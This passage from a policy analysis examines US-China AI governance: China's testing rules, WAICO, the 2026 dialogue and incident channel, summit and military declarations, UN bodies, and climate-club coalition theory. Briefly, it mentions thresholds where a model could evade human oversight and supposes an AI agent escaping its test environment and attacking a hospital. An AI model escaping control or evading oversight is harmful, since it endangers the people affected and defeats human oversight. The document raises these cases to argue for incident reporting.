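But these states cannot commit anyone else. None of them is home to a leading frontier developer, and Kazakhstan's membership of Pax Silica gives it no right to pass controlled American technology to WAICO. They also benefit from good relations with both sides, so they have reason to carry proposals but also to avoid pressing either side hard. They are therefore better placed to spread a common form or test method than to settle a dispute over inspections.

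### China's rules at home

China already requires some AI companies to assess their systems before offering them to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services.

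Much of the assessment concerns political and social content. The 2023 rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and an official technical document from 2024 calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Providers must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. China therefore has a working system of pre-release tests, but a model that avoids forbidden topics could pass them and still be able to plan a cyberattack.

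The Interim Measures also exempt research and any system that a company does not offer to the public. A laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without triggering the assessment. The Council of Europe's exemption for research leaves the same gap. According to Völkerrechtsblog, China had discussed a comprehensive AI law but had not enacted one by July 2026.

Chinese officials have started to address frontier risks in guidance. The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, is voluntary and covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments through an industry alliance, such as red-teaming their models. But in 2026 outside testers found weak safeguards in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which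 shows that guidance and promises have not been enough to secure good practice across the industry.

China's AI safety work is spread across several organisations. The China AI Safety and Development Association includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, among others. These members have the expertise to take part in joint tests, but the association does not regulate companies. An agreement that required a developer to delay a release would need the backing of a ministry or the Cyberspace Administration.

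These rules suggest that China would accept compulsory testing more readily than the United States, where developers submit models for review voluntarily. But Chinese companies report to Chinese authorities, and the system gives foreign evaluators no access. Beijing could probably accept a common list of dangerous capabilities that each government would test for at home, but admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese laboratories would be a far larger concession.

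### Common rules or influence

People who think China is seeking common rules can point to WAICO's open membership. China did not reserve a veto for itself, and it has repeatedly described the UN as the main forum for AI governance. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China's domestic rules also show that it does not oppose regulation as such.

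Those who see WAICO as a bid for influence point first to its origins. Magliveras describes it as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and Lingua Sinica notes that its emphasis on people-centred AI comes from Xi's Initiative. If members align their technical standards around Chinese products, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. Magliveras also reports a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to shape UN discussions, where a position shared by dozens of states would carry more weight than China's alone.

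The two motives can coexist, as they do in American policy, where Pax Silica protects supply chains and helps American companies find customers. The important question for a frontier agreement is whether China would accept a common rule that burdened its own developers. WAICO does not yet offer evidence that it would. Its agreement gives members ways to spread technology and align standards as soon as it takes effect, but any safety rule would need a further decision. So far, WAICO is better evidence that China seeks influence through development than that it seeks common limits on frontier models. China could still accept such limits elsewhere, since it may prefer to negotiate them directly with Washington or at the UN.

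### Where Chinese and allied texts meet

China's documents overlap most with the allied texts on safety, although both sides have kept most of their shared aims vague.

| Allied commitment | Closest Chinese position | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, in the Hiroshima code | Tests graded by risk, in the 2023 Initiative | Who tests, and for which dangers |
| Sharing incident reports, in the Call for Control | Sharing threat information, in the 2025 Action Plan | No common format or deadline |
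| Shutdown mechanisms, in the Paris Call | AI under human control, in the 2023 Initiative | No specific Chinese promise on shutdown |
| Exploring an international institution, in the Call for Control | Talks on an institution within the UN, in the 2023 Initiative | Powers and voting |
| Expertise for all regions, in the Call for Control | Training and access through WAICO | China gives this much higher priority |

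The Call for Control comes closest overall to China's terms, because it does not require members to be democracies and it combines safety with help for countries that lack expertise. China would have to accept the paper's language on independent evaluators, but could argue that Chinese institutions qualify.

China's opposition to exclusive groups conflicts directly with Pax Silica's preference for "trusted" suppliers and the San Francisco Declaration's plan to keep technology from "hostile actors". China also insists that a country's social system should not matter, which conflicts with the Council of Europe's duties on democracy. Its emphasis on sovereignty makes it hard for China to accept the European Commission's power to demand information from a developer in Beijing, even though the AI Act's safety tests resemble some that China supports.

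Outside verification is harder to classify. China's 2023 Initiative calls for AI that others can "review, monitor and trace", which could support outside verification, but it doesn't specify who would do the reviewing. If each government reviewed its own developers and shared a summary, China could accept the arrangement without changing its stated principles. The United States would then have to decide whether to rely on a summary it could not check.

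## Agreements and forums that already include China

Despite their rivalry, the United States and China have endorsed the same texts on AI at summits in Britain and India, at a military conference in The Hague, in the UN General Assembly, and after meetings between their presidents. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents. But no text that both governments support requires developers to test their models or lets either government check what the other is doing.

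### The nuclear understanding of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on it. The two sides held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's account of the meeting included the same point. This commitment was new for China, while the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022.

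Neither president signed anything, and the understanding exists only as a sentence in each government's summary of the meeting. It covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it, so a president could keep full control and still act on a false warning from an AI system that had misread radar data. Neither side could confirm the other's compliance without access to its nuclear command systems, which no nuclear power would grant. The promise was also easy to make, because both governments presumably meant to keep the decision in human hands anyway.

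At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump's administration and the Chinese government agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The article cites former American officials who said such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can hope to learn the same about American laboratories, so both sides have reason to attend but reveal little.

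### The dialogue and the incident channel

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks, and their teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and that the proposal left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry later called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

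Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results afterward. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the AI passage.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
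| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences are otherwise almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated one text and each government then put in its own terms. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but Beijing still wrote "AI". The difference matters little if both sides mean the same systems, but it could matter if one of them later argued that an incident involved only ordinary AI and fell outside the channel. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments apparently count an earlier meeting, probably the one in New York, as the first.

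The two governments have published much less about the channel. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

These gaps would matter in an emergency. Suppose an experimental American AI agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American servers. A prompt warning could stop them from taking it for a deliberate operation, but American officials would first have to learn of the escape, decide it was serious enough to report, and trust Beijing not to exploit what they disclosed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert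 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises a related argument that Christopher LaRoche made in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argued that one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more exact precedent for an AI channel than the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, so officials knew in advance which events required a message. An AI channel would need a similar list, perhaps starting with AI models that escape their developer's control or attack systems in the other country.

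A crisis line, however well designed, is useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although a serious AI incident could easily involve both.

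### The military understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the annual summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the clearest American account of what the presidents agreed on AI, which Bessent gave in a television interview the day after the meeting.

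Bessent first described the agreement broadly, saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said only that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Under the broad version, a drone could not choose and strike a single vehicle by itself. The narrow version might allow it, since one strike is probably not a major action. Neither version defines involvement, so an officer would count as involved whether they studied each target for an hour or approved a list of two hundred in a minute.

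China's published account contains no military commitment. Xi asked both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China may still have made a military commitment, as it has called for human control over weapons systems since at least 2021. But the Shenzhen understanding rests on one American official's spoken description, whereas both governments put the nuclear point in writing in Lima. More than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

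The two presidents did agree to a written text that day, together with Vladimir Putin. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons, though it would have been a natural place to extend the Lima understanding to Russia. It also has little force, as Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

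### Whether the dialogue has met

Officials have discussed AI at least once in 2026, as one item in a trade meeting in New York. The status of the November round is less clear. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the day before the APEC summit opened, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, EconoTimes reported.

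The presidents then discussed AI themselves. They may regard that conversation as the promised exchange, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of specialists. The Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

There is no public sign that the incident channel is working either. By mid-November neither government had disclosed who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should follow a warning. Some of this could be in place secretly, since governments rarely publish the details of crisis lines. But either government could announce a successful test message without revealing anything sensitive, and neither has done so.

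The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could slow even those. So far, Bessent's Treasury and the Chinese trade team have handled the talks. Their members can influence their presidents but do not test models, so an exchange on testing would also need people from CAISI and its Chinese counterparts.

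### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain began a series of larger summits in 2023, where hosts have repeatedly tried to get both governments and dozens of other states to support the same text.

| Summit | Text | Signatories | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | 10 states and the EU | Yes | No |
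| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, Feb 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 states and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 states and organisations | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley, the most inclusive of the early summits, the signatories agreed to study the dangers of advanced models together but left each country to choose its own policies. China signed on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of allied governments and leading companies met without China and agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release.

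At the Seoul summit, the hosts again invited only allied states to one of the meetings, where leaders issued a declaration. China attended the ministers' session on the second day but did not sign the ministers' statement. The ministers went into more detail than at Bletchley. They discussed thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, such as when it could evade human oversight or help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

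Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, went further than its government. It was among the first 16 developers to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. The commitments are voluntary, and the weak safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 suggest that signing them changed little at the company. Still, they are the closest thing to a rule for when to stop that both American and Chinese developers have accepted, and the two governments did not have to negotiate it with each other.

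The two powers reversed positions at the Paris summit, where China signed a statement supporting open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American objection was broader. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

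Both signed again in New Delhi. The declaration covers access to AI, skills, energy efficiency, science, economic growth and trustworthy AI. Its projects, such as a shared collection of tools for building safer systems, are voluntary. CeSIA's complaint about seven chakras and zero constraints referred to this summit, whose organisers had grouped the work under seven themes called chakras. The declaration has more than three times as many signatories as Bletchley's but contains less about catastrophic risk. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

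### Two military declarations compared

Military AI allows a closer comparison because two groups of states worked on it at the same time. The United States led one, and the Netherlands and South Korea led the other, a series of conferences called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). If China objects mainly to American leadership, we would expect it to have stayed out of the American-led group and joined REAIM. If it objects to detailed duties, its choices should depend more on what each text requires than on who led the group.

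| Text | Date | States | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Feb 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration | Nov 2023 | 47, then 58 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Sept 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

The Political Declaration is the more practical of the two early texts. States that endorse it say they will review weapons for compliance with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and gives states no way to check on one another. An early American draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

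The Call to Action, which China endorsed in The Hague, is much vaguer. Its supporters recognised the need for human oversight and invited countries to develop national strategies. Both explanations fit the evidence so far, since the text China accepted had a more neutral sponsor and also required less.

The Seoul conference in September 2024 had largely the same sponsors as before, but its Blueprint was more concrete, and China declined to endorse it. One clause called for human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a shorter version of that principle, in a brief statement with the United States rather than a longer list that dozens of other states had helped to write. South Korea is an American ally, so its role as host may have counted against the Blueprint, but the change in China's position still suggests that content and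 format matter along with sponsorship.

Neither process has made much progress since. The Political Declaration appears not to have gained any supporters since Biden left office, when it had 58. REAIM met in Spain in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the resulting principles, which include human responsibility for AI weapons, risk assessments and clear chains of command. The United States, like China, did not endorse them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears that a rival will gain by ignoring them. The dilemma is hardest to escape when nobody can verify restraint, and none of these texts provides for verification.

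### The UN bodies

Every state has a seat at the UN. Xinhua reported that in September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman again called for the UN to have the central role, while offering to continue talks with Washington.

The UN General Assembly began its work on AI in 2024 by adopting two nonbinding resolutions without a vote. The United States led one on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led one on building AI capacity in developing countries. Each country supported the other's resolution.

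In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and may include no more than two people of one nationality. The panel summarises the evidence on AI once a year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others can discuss that evidence. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. They can help governments agree on facts, which would be necessary for any later limits, but they cannot set limits or inspect laboratories.

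The United States later withdrew its support. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, China and 116 other states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". The panel nevertheless includes two American scientists and two from China.

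The Security Council has more legal power than either body, because it can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. It held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, the day Xi's visit to Washington began. But the United States and China can each veto resolutions as permanent members, so the Council cannot impose rules on frontier models if either country opposes them. This makes it more useful for recording an agreement between the two countries than for producing one.

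Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, when he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The Call for Control had similarly asked for an international institution two months earlier. A secretary-general can propose a negotiation but cannot start one without the member states. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. In the Shenzhen declaration, China, Russia and the United States promised to reform the UN so that it kept to "its fundamental mission of international peace and security". Supporters of AI governance could argue that that mission includes AI, but the Trump administration has usually argued the opposite.

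### The American position since 2025

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he said again, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, evidently because it did not consider a list of voluntary projects to be governance.

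The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. After the September summit with Xi, Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and condemned "a globalist scheme of control". Trump opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen, warning that it could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

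In 2026 Washington became more willing to discuss AI's dangers with Beijing. In the autumn, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, ChinaTechNews reported, while Chinese state media had called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fearmongering meant to help America. Within weeks the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on risks. By November Trump was saying that he and Xi both thought guardrails were good, according to Reuters. Bessent wanted to compare methods of testing models before release, a subject that Vance had pointedly avoided in Paris.

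This change is real but limited. The administration will now talk to China about alerts, testing and human control, but only if the two governments deal with each other directly and no organisation has authority over them. China says it wants the UN at the centre but has also accepted direct talks. While the American position holds, new commitments between the two powers are therefore more likely to begin in bilateral meetings than in UN forums in Geneva or New York.

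Bessent also told an audience in New York that "our interests will not always coincide", and after Shenzhen he described an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An administration that sees its lead as protection will probably resist any shared limit that might slow its own developers, even if it supports incident alerts.

### What both powers will sign

China and the United States have each declined to support AI initiatives that the other backed. In 2024 China stayed out of the Seoul summit texts and the military Blueprint, both of which the United States endorsed. In 2025 and 2026 the United States rejected the Paris statement and the UN panel, both of which China supported. Few texts have been acceptable to both governments in the same year.

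The agreements that include China fall into two groups. The first is broad declarations, such as those from Bletchley, New Delhi and APEC, which describe risks or opportunities and leave each state to decide what to do. APEC's members, including China and the United States, adopted an initiative on AI innovation, skills and infrastructure in 2025, and the Chinese official who chaired the 2026 preparations spoke of "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The second group is short understandings between presidents on a single danger, such as an AI system launching nuclear weapons, where each side would want restraint even if it distrusted the other.

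The texts in both groups have much the same gaps. None defines a dangerous capability, sets a deadline for reporting, names an official who must act or mentions chips. They also place no duties on developers, so OpenAI and Z.ai could ignore them all without breaking a promise their governments had made on their behalf.

The incident channel could become an exception, because it works only if someone sends a particular message at a particular time. If the United States and China agreed on even three or four kinds of event that required a warning, that commitment would be more specific than anything both have signed so far. If one government later discovered an incident that the other had not reported, it would also have evidence that the other had broken the agreement.

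## Why small groups of states grow or stay small

The texts that both the United States and China have signed require little of either government. Agreements between states are seldom both demanding and widely supported. Economists and political scientists have studied why, mostly in climate policy, where every state shares the harm and no authority can force states to act. They have also looked for ways for a small group with demanding rules to draw in other states.

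### The free-rider problem

A state free rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) explains the temptation with a model in which each government weighs the cost of cutting emissions only against the harm those emissions do to its own country. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide causes $25 of damage worldwide, $4 of it in the United States. A US government that considered only American interests would make only the cuts that cost less than $4 a tonne, although the world would gain from cuts costing up to $25.

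In the simplest version of the model, countries differ only in size, and each country's effort is proportional to its share of the world economy. Average effort, as a fraction of the ideal, is the sum of the squares of those shares. Ten equal countries would make 10 × 0.1², or a tenth, of the ideal effort. Using the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus estimates average effort at about 12% of the ideal.

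Frontier AI fits this model only partly. A hacking tool from one country can harm hospitals in fifty others, so the government that could have stopped it bears a fraction of the damage, as with carbon emissions. But restraint in AI also brings a competitive disadvantage that the climate model leaves out. A developer that holds back may lose customers to a rival that does not, and its government may lose a military lead, which strengthens the temptation to free ride. On the other hand, free riding on safety may protect a state less than free riding on climate. Because emissions add up, a cut in any country helps all of them. If a single runaway AI system could cause a catastrophe, however, a state whose own laboratories take that risk gains little from its neighbours' caution.

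### Why large, demanding coalitions fall apart

No court or police force can make states keep an environmental treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study agreements that states would keep out of self-interest. In the first, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders depend on one another. In the second, countries deal with each other indefinitely and can punish a cheat, but a threat of punishment is credible only if the others would carry it out instead of renegotiating. In both models, an agreement can do little better than no agreement when many countries share a resource.

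Suppose that each unit of restraint by any state gives every state a benefit of 1, and that a state loses *x*²/2 by undertaking *x* units. A state acting alone stops at one unit. A group of *m* states that seeks the best joint result asks each member for *m* units, because each unit benefits all *m* members.

| Members | Units asked of each | Net gain if a member stays | Net gain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
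| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

In a group of four, the members undertake 16 units of effort in total. Each gets a benefit of 16, minus 8 for the burden of its own effort, for a net gain of 8. If one leaves, the other three reduce their effort to three units each. The leaver undertakes one unit, so it gets a benefit of 10, minus 0.5 for its own effort, for a net gain of 9.5. Leaving is even more attractive in larger groups because each member has to do more.

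Only groups of two or three states are stable, which matches Nordhaus's result for identical countries. If ten such countries formed pairs, they would make a fifth of the ideal effort. He calls this the "small coalition paradox" and suggests that the United States and China may have formed such a pair with their 2014 climate agreement.

This is better news for AI than for climate, because two states have jurisdiction over nearly all the frontier developers, so a stable agreement between them could cover most of the problem. But the calculation assumes that each side can see what the other does, and a training run inside a private data centre is very hard to observe from outside.

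Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, distinguishes getting states to join a treaty from getting members to comply with it, two tasks often lumped together as "enforcement". A trade restriction might do both, but he warned that one strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to split the climate problem into separate but linked agreements.

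### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus was more willing to use trade. Members of his proposed club would each keep a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, using whatever policy they liked. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in producing the goods. Because the tariff would penalize non-members through trade, members would not have to punish free riders by polluting more themselves.

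He tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. For each region, the model estimates the cost of cutting emissions, the damage those cuts would avoid and the effect of tariffs on its trade. It then searches for a stable group, which no set of regions could benefit from joining or leaving.

His example for the United States shows how the penalty changes the decision. In it, the minimum carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have already joined.

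| US gains and losses, $ billion a year | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Result with no tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on trade | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Result with the tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off staying outside, but with the tariff it is $44.1 billion better off joining. Much of the change comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and that gain would shrink as they joined.

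Nordhaus then ran the model for four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5% to secure over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining.

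Some regions joined more often than others. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and the EU in 83%, compared with 70% for the United States, 63% for China, 53% for India and 45% for South Africa. Open economies with clean industry had the most to lose from tariffs and the least to pay for membership. China also wanted a weaker club than the United States did. In one set of runs, the carbon price that suited China best was $14, compared with $28 for the United States.

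The result at $100 has the clearest lesson for AI. Membership becomes more burdensome as the club demands more, while the penalty for staying out remains the same. A membership benefit large enough to persuade China to report serious incidents might be far too small to persuade it to delay a frontier model.

Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful for AI. First, Nordhaus assumed that new trade rules would forbid outsiders to retaliate, but China has already shown that it can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Second, he chose tariffs partly because small ones benefit the countries that impose them, which makes the threat to impose them believable. A country that refuses to sell chips, however, loses revenue. Its government might accept that loss for security reasons, but its chip companies have a continuing reason to lobby against the restrictions.

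He also left out payments between members, which can make a group unstable. If three states share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a different pair can then overturn that division in the same way. Members of a large AI club that distributed chips or computing time could have this kind of dispute, but the United States and China on their own could not, because neither would have a third member to side with.

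### Joining while losing

A state may join a club voluntarily and still wish that nobody had founded it. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, uses "go-it-alone power" for the founders' ability to remove the option that such a state liked best, which was having no club. Suppose a country's position is worth 10 before a club exists. Once its neighbours form one, staying out is worth 6 and joining is worth 8. The country joins, but it is 2 worse off than before.

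In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber applies this to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once the United States and Canada had agreed to free trade with each other, Mexico could no longer choose a North America in which nobody had preferential access. In *Ruling the World*, he argues that the losers stay in such arrangements because many of the winners would go on benefiting without them. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance credited the book with new insights into why states join, but disputed its explanation for the growth of international institutions, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*

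A climate club can leave a region worse off than it would be with no club, but this is uncommon. In Nordhaus's model runs, it happened in about 12% of cases, mostly to South Africa and a group of former Soviet states, whose economies depend heavily on carbon.

Allied states have some go-it-alone power over AI supply chains, because they can trade chips and machinery among themselves and leave China with less. They have much less power over safety, because Chinese developers could soon build their own versions of whatever allied developers held back. Unlike the founders Gruber describes, the founders of a frontier safety agreement could not ignore China's refusal to join. China can also found its own organisations, as it did with WAICO, so being outside an allied club would hurt it less than the club's founders might intend.

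### Starting with the committed

Multilateral organisations usually grow over time. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that founders can benefit from choosing the order in which states join, starting with those that want the most cooperation and admitting the others later according to their preferences. The outcome then depends on the rules and the order of entry as well as on what the full membership wants.

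The order in which states join can affect how strong the rules are. In a hypothetical case, four states prefer testing rules of strength 10, 8, 5 and 2, and every decision needs consensus. If all four negotiate together, the least willing state can hold the rules at 2. If the first two start alone, they can settle on 8. The other two must then accept 8 or stay out, and if they join, they can't weaken the rules without the founders' consent.

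Starting with a small group works only if the first members' cooperation is valuable before others join and makes outsiders want to join. The states keenest on AI agreements are mostly not the most important ones. Finland and Norway, which launched the Call for Control, have no leading frontier developer. The EU is the strongest candidate among the keen states because foreign developers want access to its market. A founding group that included the United States would cover the frontier, but only until Chinese developers caught up.

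Founders must also be able to rank states from most to least willing, and for AI there may be no single ranking. China is probably more willing than the United States to make tests compulsory, but less willing to let foreigners run them. Preferences also change with governments, as US preferences did between the Seoul and Paris summits.

A group that admits new members has to keep them from weakening the founders' rules. A strict accession procedure like the Council of Europe's can protect those rules. The Call for Control and the Paris Call have no such barrier, but they contain so few firm duties that a new member would have little to weaken. China has asked for an equal voice, which it would hardly have if it joined on terms that others had already set.

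Even when these conditions hold, growth takes time. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, a paper on climate policy, calls gradual growth the most promising political route but says it may be too slow to avert catastrophe. Chinese developers are only months behind, so if a club waited until its rules had matured before admitting China, the models it was designed to control might already be in circulation.

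### Several agreements instead of one

States may never converge on a single agreement. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) argue that a regime complex, a loose set of overlapping institutions, is likely when powerful states want different things. Climate change involves many problems, from measuring emissions to paying for new technology, and no single institution suits them all. Groups that benefit from a narrow arrangement also resist merging it into a wider one. And states act at different times, so the first to act build institutions that suit themselves and then find them hard to change.

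All of this applies to AI, where tracking chips, testing models and warning a rival about an accident need different members and levels of trust. A single organisation would have to settle every dispute before it could do any of these tasks.

Keohane and Victor compare a regime complex with the single regimes that states might agree to, such as the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set no emission limits for developing countries and which the United States never ratified. They do not think a regime complex is better than the best imaginable single regime. One comprehensive body can also block useful action. Kazakhstan spent more than a decade trying to join the group of countries with binding Kyoto targets so that it could trade carbon credits, but the procedures kept it out.

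Separate institutions can change states' incentives in different ways. Keohane and Victor describe four, and each has a possible counterpart in AI.

| Incentive | Their example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from moving first | Low-carbon technology | Selling safety tests or secure systems |
| Benefits at home | Less soot means cleaner local air | Protecting model weights also protects the company |
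| Exclusion | Ports turn away ships that break pollution rules | Markets closed to untested models |
| Reciprocity in a small group | A few countries limited the hunting of North Pacific fur seals | US and Chinese restraint, each conditional on the other's |

The first two need no agreement with China, since a developer may protect its weights for its own sake. Exclusion works only if the member states control a market or technology that China wants. Reciprocity requires each side to see what the other is doing. Keohane and Victor recommend small steps, so that each party's next move depends on the other's last one. This suits two governments that distrust each other better than a single large promise that either could break.

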